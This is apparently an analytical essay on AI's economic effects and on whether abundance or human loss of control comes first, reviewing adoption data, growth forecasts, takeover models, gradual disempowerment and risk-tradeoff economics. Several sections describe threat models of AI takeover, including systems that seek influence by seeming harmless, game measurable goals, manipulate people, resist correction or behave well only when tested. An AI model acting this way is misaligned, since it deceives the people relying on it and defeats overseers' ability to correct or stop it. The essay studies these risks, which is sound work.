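About a quarter of American workplaces now use AI, and another 28% expect to start within six months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use it.

The trend is harder to interpret than the level because the survey question changed. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, traces the Census figure from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. It then jumped to about 18%, mainly because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, not just in producing goods and services. The rise since then reflects a real increase in use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that use among firms with at least 250 employees went from around 30% in February to around 40%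 in October. The latest questionnaires replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", on the White House's orders, which may again make the figures hard to compare over time.

A firm can also count as using AI while using it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, and the executives expected productivity to rise by a total of 1.4% over the next three. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

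Erdil and Barnett's waves of automation should be visible in employment, but so far they are hard to find. When the Census Bureau asked firms last winter how AI had changed their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, little more than one per thousand American jobs. Lichtenberg writes that announced cuts attributed to AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 but fell to 1,265 in October.

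These counts miss firms that stop hiring. Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, and Carollo and colleagues see some effect on people early in their careers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman thinks the larger wave of layoffs has only been delayed.

### Why the gains may be late

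In software, a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in what reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match either. People still have to decide what to build, test it, approve it and find users, so these steps become the bottleneck.

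New technologies have often taken years to affect productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Fortune, 2026). Productivity picked up in the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised around computers. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find a hint of the same delay with AI. American executives believe AI has already made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than they think.

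If AI follows this pattern, weak growth in 2026 is a poor predictor of growth in 2032. But the delay doesn't support the economy-first argument, which holds only if the effects of automation appear before the most powerful AI does. With a ten-year lag, the economy could still accelerate first if AI takes thirty years to become dangerous, but not if it takes three.

### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the general public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast American economic growth twice, once based on everything they believed and once assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them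 on cost and reliability.

| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–29, all considered | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, all considered | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for mid-century growth under that scenario was still below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, though their 80% ranges typically ran from 1% to 7%. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey, many based their forecasts on the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and on the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

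Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. So proof that AI has become extremely capable wouldn't settle the argument about growth.

Other economists expect rapid progress in AI without explosive economic growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives one reason. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things machines can't do. Televisions have become cheaper while child care has become more expensive, for example,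 and growth increasingly depends on sectors where productivity rises slowly.

Economic models can produce much faster growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American GDP grows by 15% a year. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The paper presents these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

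Low growth forecasts are bad news for anyone who hopes for abundance first, though people often take them as reassurance about AI. At 3.5% growth a year, output takes 20 years to double. If AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030 and the forecasts are right, abundance would not arrive until long afterwards, and any loss of control in the 2030s would come first.

### Research has moved faster than output

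AI's record in hard reasoning looks very different. In 2026 an OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports wider progress, with 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

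Mathematics is a favourable case because it needs no laboratory. AI research is more important because it could speed up everything else. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but even half that figure would be a large increase in six months.

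METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before doesn't prove that AI research can accelerate without more computing power. A twofold speedup is well within the fivefold ceiling in the example above, and the company has also been adding computers. The order of events challenges Erdil and Barnett more directly, because AI is taking over research inside a leading laboratory while three-quarters of American workplaces don't use it at all.

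### Oversight in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Faster research would matter less for control if developers were instead getting better at supervising their systems.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it may slow down or hold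 back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

If the report is right, growth statistics have become an even worse guide to what AI can do, because they reflect only the models that customers can use. This resembles Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario, except that these companies may be holding back their best AI because they don't trust it.

### What the evidence supports

The events of 2026 count against Erdil and Barnett's prediction that upheaval in ordinary work would come before AI transformed research, but less against the rest of their argument. They expected AI to manage abstract reasoning before practical skills, and mathematical proof is highly abstract. No company has automated the whole job of an AI researcher, let alone a medical scientist's. Most of AI's economic value could still come from ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett argue, even if research is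 automated first.

The proofs also do not show that anyone has lost control, because a system can solve a famous problem and still follow instructions. Withholding a model is a form of control, although the difficulty of containing the same model in tests suggests that this control may be fragile. The evidence therefore makes it more likely that dangerous capabilities will arrive before rapid growth, but it does not show whether developers will find a way to manage them.

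The most useful economic measure for judging which comes first is productivity growth outside the industries that build data centres. If it stayed at 4–5% for several years, AI would clearly be doing a lot of the economy's work. Factory construction would have to recover before robots could multiply, and a wave of automation would show up in answers to the Census Bureau's question about employment. Abundance itself would require world output to grow by at least 10% a year and essentials to take a smaller share of household budgets.

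For research, the best test is whether progress speeds up at a company whose computing power stays the same. If it did, the main constraint in Erdil and Barnett's argument would be weaker than they assumed. The gap between the best internal models and the best public ones also matters, because as it widens, customers and voters see less of what existing AI can do.

Control is the hardest to measure. Outside evaluators could check whether developers can reliably detect dangerous behaviour, correct it and shut a system down when it has reasons to resist. If developers can do all this and productivity takes off, abundance is probably on course to come first. If supervision keeps getting harder while productivity barely moves, loss of control is more likely to come first. Good test results would be only partly reassuring, because a sufficiently capable AI might behave well only during tests.

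## Whether very fast growth requires handing decisions to machines

The arguments so far treat fast growth and loss of control as separate effects of AI that could come in either order. In Growiec and Prettner's model, growth becomes explosive only after an AI takeover, because people decide too slowly to run a fully automated economy. If the model is right, no society can have explosive growth first and sort out control afterwards.

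A takeover here means that AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. This could happen without force if people willingly give up their authority, either because AI makes better decisions than they do or because they are losing to competitors who have already given up theirs.

### Why full automation would change growth

The April 2026 version of the model divides production into physical action, which Growiec and Prettner call hardware, and the information that directs it, which they call software. A bakery, for example, needs ovens and also someone or something to decide what goes into them. They write total output as:

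Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

- Y is output, and F is the rule for how hardware and software combine to produce it.
- K is capital, meaning all machines, including computers. α is the amount of physical action each unit of capital performs, so αK is the economy's hardware.
- N is the number of people and h is their average skill, so hN is human thinking.
- χK is the computing power within that capital and ψ is the efficiency of the algorithms running on it, so ψχK is machine thinking.
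- A is the general level of technology, which makes both kinds of thinking more productive.

More hardware is little use without more software, and vice versa, because the two are complements. Human and machine thinking are substitutes that add together, so machines could do all of the thinking.

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of physical action and one unit of thinking. Each of 100 people supplies one unit of thinking, and each machine supplies one unit of physical action. In the last column, each machine can also supply one unit of thinking.

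| Machines | Output if only people can think | Output if machines can think too |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 100 | 400 |

In the model, extra machines add little output when only people can think. When machines can think too, doubling the machines doubles output, and the number of people hardly matters. For a very large stock of machines, the equation simplifies to Y ≈ αa_K K, where a_K is a constant.

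When output is proportional to the stock of machines, it can grow very fast, because machines can make more machines. If $100 of machines produced $50 of output a year, and $30 of that went into new machines while $5 of old ones wore out, output would grow by 25% a year without any new inventions. Growiec and Prettner's forecast of 20–30% annual growth is based on this reasoning and assumes that energy and other supplies will keep up.

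If people still have to do some of the thinking, the economy soon has more machines than they can direct. Long-run growth then depends on technology that makes human work more productive, as it does today. Growiec and Prettner count management, politics and military command among the tasks that production needs. Even if machines did everything else, people doing these jobs would limit output. Growiec and Prettner therefore conclude that explosive growth requires an AI takeover.

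### Four probabilities and four outcomes

Growiec and Prettner set out the possible futures as a tree with four forks. Transformative AI arrives within a chosen period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is "non-corrigible", meaning nobody can correct its goals after discovering a mistake.

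They use "doom" for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. An AI can cause it by having bad goals from the start, or by having good goals that go wrong later and that it refuses to change:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is 0.5, the path where goals are bad from the start has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the path where good goals go wrong has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The total is 18.75%. The table compares this case with two others from the paper. All three are illustrations, since no one has good estimates of the four probabilities.

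| Outcome | All four are 0.5 | AI usually stays under control (p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3, p₄ = 0.5) | AI usually takes over and is usually friendly (p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.8, p₃ = 0.1, p₄ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster growth under human control | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| Lasting abundance after a takeover | 6.25% | 10.5% | 64.8% |
| Doom | 18.75% | 19.5% | 15.2% |

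The chance of doom is similar in each case, but the chance of lasting abundance ranges from about 6% to 65%, so people who agree on how dangerous AI is could still disagree widely about its likely benefits.

In no branch of this tree does explosive abundance come before a takeover, but it can come between a takeover and doom. An AI with nearly the right goals might deliver decades of growth while some pollutant built up, and then refuse to change course. It might also stop working and leave people with factories they did not know how to run.

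Even the best branch involves a loss of control, since people couldn't correct the AI and would have no say in how it shared out the wealth. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI maximising total consumption would ignore how consumption was distributed, whereas one maximising the consumption of the worst-off person would redistribute until everyone had the same. Because so much would depend on goals that nobody could change afterwards, they conclude that society should spend far more on AI safety beforehand.

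### How much would human decisions slow things down?

Growiec and Prettner's model shows that human decisions could hold growth back, but not by how much. They write that transformative AI under human control would speed up economic growth. Yet when they calculate the benefits of a takeover, they set growth without one at 1.75% a year, based on historical data. At that rate, output takes 40 years to double. The calculation therefore compares explosive growth after a takeover with growth at the historical rate, and leaves out the cases in between, including faster growth under human control.

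Growth of 10% a year, which the model leaves out, could be enough for abundance, since output would rise tenfold in 24 years. China grew at nearly that rate for three decades while humans made all the decisions, although it could copy existing technology from richer countries. It is uncertain whether AI could give the whole world such growth without a takeover, but nothing in the model rules it out.

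The number of decisions also doesn't have to grow as fast as output. A minister can approve a thousand power stations almost as quickly as ten, particularly if AI has prepared the plans. Inspecting each site would take longer, and somebody might reasonably want a person to do it. How much human decisions slow growth depends on which ones people insist on making themselves.

Another difficulty is that Growiec's earlier work found that fully automating either production or research would be enough for explosive growth. If research alone is enough, machines could presumably run the laboratories while people kept control of the courts and the army. Growiec and Prettner don't explain why a takeover of politics would then be necessary. Their better argument is that competition will tempt someone to remove humans from decision-making as long as their decisions keep growth below its potential.

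The most important distinction is between making decisions and being able to overrule them. Shareholders don't choose a company's suppliers, but they can replace the managers who do. If AI made a million decisions a day and people blocked a hundred of them, the economy would run almost as fast as it would without human intervention. This wouldn't count as a takeover under Growiec and Prettner's definition, because humans could still interfere. The *AI 2040* scenario relies on a similar arrangement to combine very fast growth with human control.

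### Whether a veto would keep working

A veto is only useful if people know when to use it and can withstand the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how both conditions might fail. Companies replace managers with AI to stay competitive. Business then moves so quickly that they need more AI to keep up. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure would risk a collapse, and people have forgotten how to do the work themselves. Turning off a hospital's AI might cause a few hours of disruption in the first year but patient deaths by the tenth.

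The AI might also prevent humans from taking back power. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano argued that humans would eventually be unable to reverse a transfer of power, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the reversal. Most of those actors would by then be AI systems.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence now from having permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. A country that relied on AI for everything could still have a realistic way to regain influence if it kept trained staff and regularly practised running things without AI, much as hospitals test their backup generators. But practice is expensive, and a rival that skipped it would grow faster.

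Explosive growth requires people to stop making most decisions, but it doesn't strictly require them to lose control. Giving up those decisions does make a loss of control easier, and competition gives people a reason to neglect precautions against it.

### Getting richer while losing control

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes what this might be like to live through. He starts by noting that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn to reduce *reported* crime by trying different things and counting the reports. Preventing crime is harder to measure, so a police force that relied on such an AI might drift into suppressing complaints and hiding its failures, while its figures looked excellent.

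At first, people would notice the problem and choose better measures. Later, the system would become too complicated for them to fix without AI, and that AI would be pursuing measurable goals of its own. Christiano suspects there would be no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

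Looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals Christiano has in mind. This makes it hard to tell from economic data whether abundance has arrived, because the figures could keep improving after they stopped reflecting how people live. He imagines that even investors might be fooled, trying to use their growing profits to change the world while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

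The essay also describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, which they could best gain by seeming useful and harmless. They would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, which might happen during a war or a serious cyberattack. Even without such a disaster, military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens.

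Some readers took this to be a fairly peaceful way to lose control. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that AI would end up commanding the armed forces, and that the essay should have said so. Christiano agreed that he had understated how bad the end would be. He added that the gradual stage might look short to an outsider, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later. That would leave little time for a physical boom, so this kind of prosperity might fall well short of abundance.

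Christiano was describing what would happen if developers failed to make AI that tries to do what people want. In 2019, he thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### How firms, states and culture could push one another along

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions. They presented a version of this argument, *Position* (2025), at a machine-learning conference in a category for papers that argue for a view and don't have to report experiments. Their evidence is therefore mostly reasoning and historical comparison.

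They think companies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and shop, but perhaps more because these institutions need people to function. Workers can strike, officials can stall, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does all of these jobs, that protection disappears without anyone abolishing it.

The loss in one area then makes the others worse. Suppose it begins with an insurance company:

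1. The company lets AI set prices and settle claims without review, because reviewing them makes it slower than its rivals. The rivals do the same. Young people stop training for insurance jobs, so after a few years there is hardly anyone left who could take the work back.
2. The profits go to the company's owners and its AI suppliers. They spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation and on winning over the public.
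3. The government supports the people who lost their jobs, using taxes on AI profits. It now depends less on their work, and they depend more on its payments. It also lets AI draft laws and help run the police, partly to keep up with other countries.
4. People get more of their news, advice and company from AI, which is endlessly patient with them. Harmful ideas used to have a natural limit, because a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive one would fail and take the idea down with it. An idea that AI can spread by itself has no such limit.
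5. With a less independent public and a government that needs AI revenue, the next industry to automate faces less resistance, and the cycle repeats.

The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. Generous benefits replace people's dependence on employers with dependence on the state. If the state polices AI-generated culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more power over the state helps only if AI hasn't already shaped what they want.

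The cycle could start before AI can do any job alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Teams whose work is cheaper could drive out people who work without AI, even if that work reflects human values less well. In that case, work would drift away from human values even with a human in every office.

### Rich but powerless

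Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Suppose the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of it fell from 100% to 1%. People would have ten times as much as before, but no influence over 99% of what the economy did. If they had to bid against the rest of the economy for land and energy, being ten times richer might not be enough to meet their basic needs.

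David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, expects roughly this order. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that in the short run "this probably looks really good for the average human". Nearly all goods and services would get cheaper, and people might enjoy luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them. The frightening stage would begin when a basic resource such as land or power became scarce again. A family's acre might then look like an outrageous waste, because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds.

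In Duvenaud's account, abundance comes before the visible harm, but probably not before the loss of control. He thinks people could lose the competition for political power before they lose the competition for resources. By the time land ran short, they might have no way to protect their claim to it.

He estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, whatever the route. He thinks the most likely route starts with gradual disempowerment and ends with a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. He would lower the estimate to 5–10% if he thought a world of flourishing, competing machines was a good outcome.

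### The main objections

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced, and asked in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, when humans had ever been in control. He expects many people to own AI because it is getting cheap to copy, and he sees no reason to think American and Chinese AIs would conspire against humanity. He considers "checks and balances forever" much more likely.

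Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that nobody had predicted a conspiracy, and that the argument needs only competition in which each person or company gains by giving its AI more freedom. He thinks humans would have to coordinate to prevent this, which they are bad at. He also doubts that checks and balances among AIs would protect humans, since those among humans have never done much for monkeys.

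This answers Cowen on collusion, but not on ownership. Mowshowitz expects many owners to release their AIs as independent agents because that is more efficient. The rough notes *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* explain that this doesn't follow, because an owner could let an AI invest without supervision and still keep all the profits. If AIs earn no wages, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them.

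The notes predict that most people would lose out while a few owners and officials became extremely powerful. That would be a different kind of disaster, because humans would still control the AI. For everyone to lose control, those owners and officials would have to lose it too, and the notes question how that could happen to a few dozen leaders with honest, superhuman advisers. The advisers would warn them, and a group that small should be able to reach a deal. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme human concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

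When Wiblin raised the point about ownership, Duvenaud answered with historical examples. The English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples show that legal ownership doesn't guarantee power, but in each case power passed to other humans. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share of the income forever.

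The notes also question whether AI could remain only slightly misaligned for long. If it is fairly trustworthy, people can use millions of copies to make it more trustworthy. The danger is an ordinary AI takeover if it is untrustworthy enough to sabotage that work. Shulman made much the same argument to Christiano in 2019. And if AI is trustworthy, letting it make decisions might be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a fair defence of delegation, but if the transfer were irreversible, there would be no remedy for misplaced trust.

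Despite these doubts, the notes include a version of the gradual story that their author found more convincing than expected. About twenty AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people who use slightly misaligned AI get ahead. They adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as not caring what happens in twenty years, and choose AI that flatters them over AI that tells them the truth. This requires leaders to be unwilling to hear bad news, but not stupid. Sensible people hold out but control less of the economy each year.

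*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises the assumption that AI progress will be uninterrupted. This assumption is a particular problem for accounts in which AI weakens political and economic institutions until they risk collapse. A society in that condition might well stop building chips and power stations, and AI progress would stall before the machines could operate without people.

Finally, if the problem is gradual, there might be time to solve it gradually. The notes suggest waiting until it is easier to understand and then using AI to help fix it. But Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come within a few years, long before the worst effects. He cites a researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years but human extinction only in 10 to 20, because robots are hard to build.

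Mowshowitz also doubts that the most obvious fix, a law requiring humans to approve important decisions, would achieve much. The people giving approval would know that the AI understood the matter better than they did and that they would probably lose their jobs if they kept slowing it down, so they would have strong reasons not to veto its decisions.

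## How much risk a richer society should accept

The power to veto AI's decisions matters only if people sometimes have good reason to use it. They have one if the next step might kill them and they are already rich enough to do without it. Economists study this choice by imagining a "social planner" who weighs growth against the risk of extinction on everyone's behalf. Their models show what a society should choose given certain values, which may not be what its voters want.

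### How quickly extra consumption loses value

The models measure how good a year of life is with a number called utility. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

- c is yearly consumption per person. Today's American average, about $40,000, counts as 1.
- γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.
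- ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero.

If γ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use a logarithm instead: u = ū + ln c.

To choose ū, Jones starts from the usual American estimate that the life of a 40-year-old is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times yearly consumption. This makes ū 7 when γ is 2, and 6 in the logarithmic case.

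With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never reach 7, no matter how rich people become. Suppose AI would either kill everyone, with probability p, or permanently double everyone's consumption. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × u(2c) is greater than u(c), so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − u(c)/u(2c). At today's consumption, that is 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%. For a society ten times richer, it is 1 − 6.9/6.95, or 0.7%.

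| Consumption before doubling | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 0.07% | 0.0006% |

Abundance makes caution more worthwhile in every column, but how much more depends heavily on γ. Becoming ten times richer lowers the acceptable risk by about a quarter if γ is 1 and by more than nine-tenths if γ is 2. Most estimates put γ above 1, and values up to 2 are standard. But economists infer γ from choices about work, saving and money, and people may not think about extinction in the same way.

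### When to stop

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. That value is 6 today. With γ = 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a total extinction risk of about 4%. With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times richer and have faced a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the threshold would be 5, which is below today's value, so society should never start using AI.

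Jones made up these risks to illustrate the trade-off. His second model instead calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking to get AI, if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year.

| Highest acceptable one-off risk | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
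| AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. It would raise utility from 6 to 7, but ordinary growth would eventually provide part of that gain anyway, and after discounting, that part is worth half of the full gain. Without ordinary growth, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

Longer lives justify accepting much more risk than extra consumption does. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The model discounts the future by 1% a year plus the death rate, so the present value of a constant yearly utility rises from 1/0.02 = 50 times the yearly amount to 1/0.015 ≈ 67 times. That alone justifies a risk of about 25%. Extra years of healthy life don't lose value in the way that extra goods do, such as a tenth car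 compared with the first.

The best reason to take the risk is therefore medicine rather than abundance. If AI had already provided most of the cures while people still controlled it, taking further risks would mainly increase consumption, and the much lower limits on acceptable risk would apply.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

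His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, at most half of which money could remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of what is removable. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, more than three times the share of GDP that Americans now spend on data centres. These figures assume that the planner puts no value on future generations. If the planner also cares about as many future people as are alive now, spending in the main case rises to 29.5% of GDP.

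In about a third of the simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main case, for example, the best amount would be zero. So the result depends on whether safety research works, which nobody has measured well.

Growiec and Prettner, who assume that explosive growth can happen only after an AI takeover, find even stronger reasons for caution. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and a takeover raises growth to 30%. Society should then accept at most a 0.28% chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45%.

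The 0.28% figure depends on an unusually high value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 years in Jones's work. Using Jones's value in the same calculation would raise the limit to about 16%.

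Their estimate of how much society should give up is less sensitive to this choice. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life would lower that only to about 80%. Because consumption grows by 30% a year, living on an eighth of it would leave people only seven or eight years behind where they would otherwise have been, although the first few years would be very hard.

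In Jones's model, society has to pay for safety before it knows whether the catastrophe will happen. If the point of no return comes before the boom, the money has to come out of today's incomes.

### Why risk might rise and then fall

Jones assumes that a society that avoids AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping development can also be dangerous. A world that stopped with today's nuclear weapons would have to live with them forever, and even a small yearly risk would eventually lead to disaster.

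In their main model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for systems that detect new diseases. δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how much technology raises it, and β measures how much giving up consumption lowers it.

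In one of their examples, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the risk doubles. If they instead keep consumption where it was, x falls by half, and the risk falls to 2 × ¼ = ½ of its earlier level. Better technology can therefore make people safer without making them poorer, if they use the gains for safety.

A poor society should accept the growing risk at first, because it gains a lot from extra consumption and has a less valuable future to protect. As it gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it should eventually give up enough consumption to bring the risk down. Economists have described pollution in the same way, as rising with industry and then falling once people can afford clean air.

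In their example, where γ is 1.5, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. If γ were 1 or less, catastrophe would eventually be certain, because the planner would never give up enough consumption.

This creates an argument for growing faster. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years. But whether speed helps depends on where the risk comes from:

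- *Living with a technology.* Suppose the danger is 1% a year and lasts until people invent a remedy. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 39%. If they work twice as fast and need only 25 years, it is about 22%.
- *Developing a technology.* Suppose people have to build 50 increasingly powerful systems, each with a 1% chance of escaping control. The total risk is about 39% whether they take 50 years or 25. It would be higher if rushing made each system more dangerous.

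AI probably involves both kinds of risk. In a 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. But their argument for speed is about technology in general. Developing vaccines faster while slowing research on dangerous pathogens could be safer than speeding up both. They also show with an example that faster growth can make survival less likely if safety measures don't speed up too. AI that advances faster than governments can respond might be such a case.

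The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version of the model in which consumption caused the risk. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thought technology was the more plausible cause of the most worrying risks, so being willing to consume less might not help. The 2024 version addresses part of this objection by letting technology raise the risk directly. But it still assumes that giving up enough consumption can make any technology safe, which may not be true of AI.

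### What happens when society can't stop

Jones's first model and the rise and fall of risk both depend on people being able to change course once they are rich. To see how much that ability is worth, suppose γ is 2 and each new generation of AI doubles consumption but has a 3% chance of killing everyone.

Starting from a consumption of 1, society should accept the first two doublings, for which the risk limits are 7.7% and 3.7%, and refuse the third, for which the limit is 1.8%. It would then be four times richer and have run a total risk of about 6%. Its expected utility, meaning utility multiplied by the chance of survival, would be 6.35, which is higher than the 6 it would have had without AI.

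Now suppose that humans lose control during the first doubling, and the AI continues through ten of them. Survivors are about a thousand times richer, but the total risk is 26%, and expected utility is only 5.16. Even five doublings would have been worse than never starting. The two cases involve the same technology and differ only in whether people can refuse the third doubling.

People might not notice the loss of control when it happened. A society that still controlled its AI would have allowed the first two doublings anyway, so for a while both societies would behave the same way and grow equally rich. People wouldn't discover that they couldn't stop until they first wanted to. A society that expects to become cautious later therefore has to protect its ability to stop even while it has little wish to stop.

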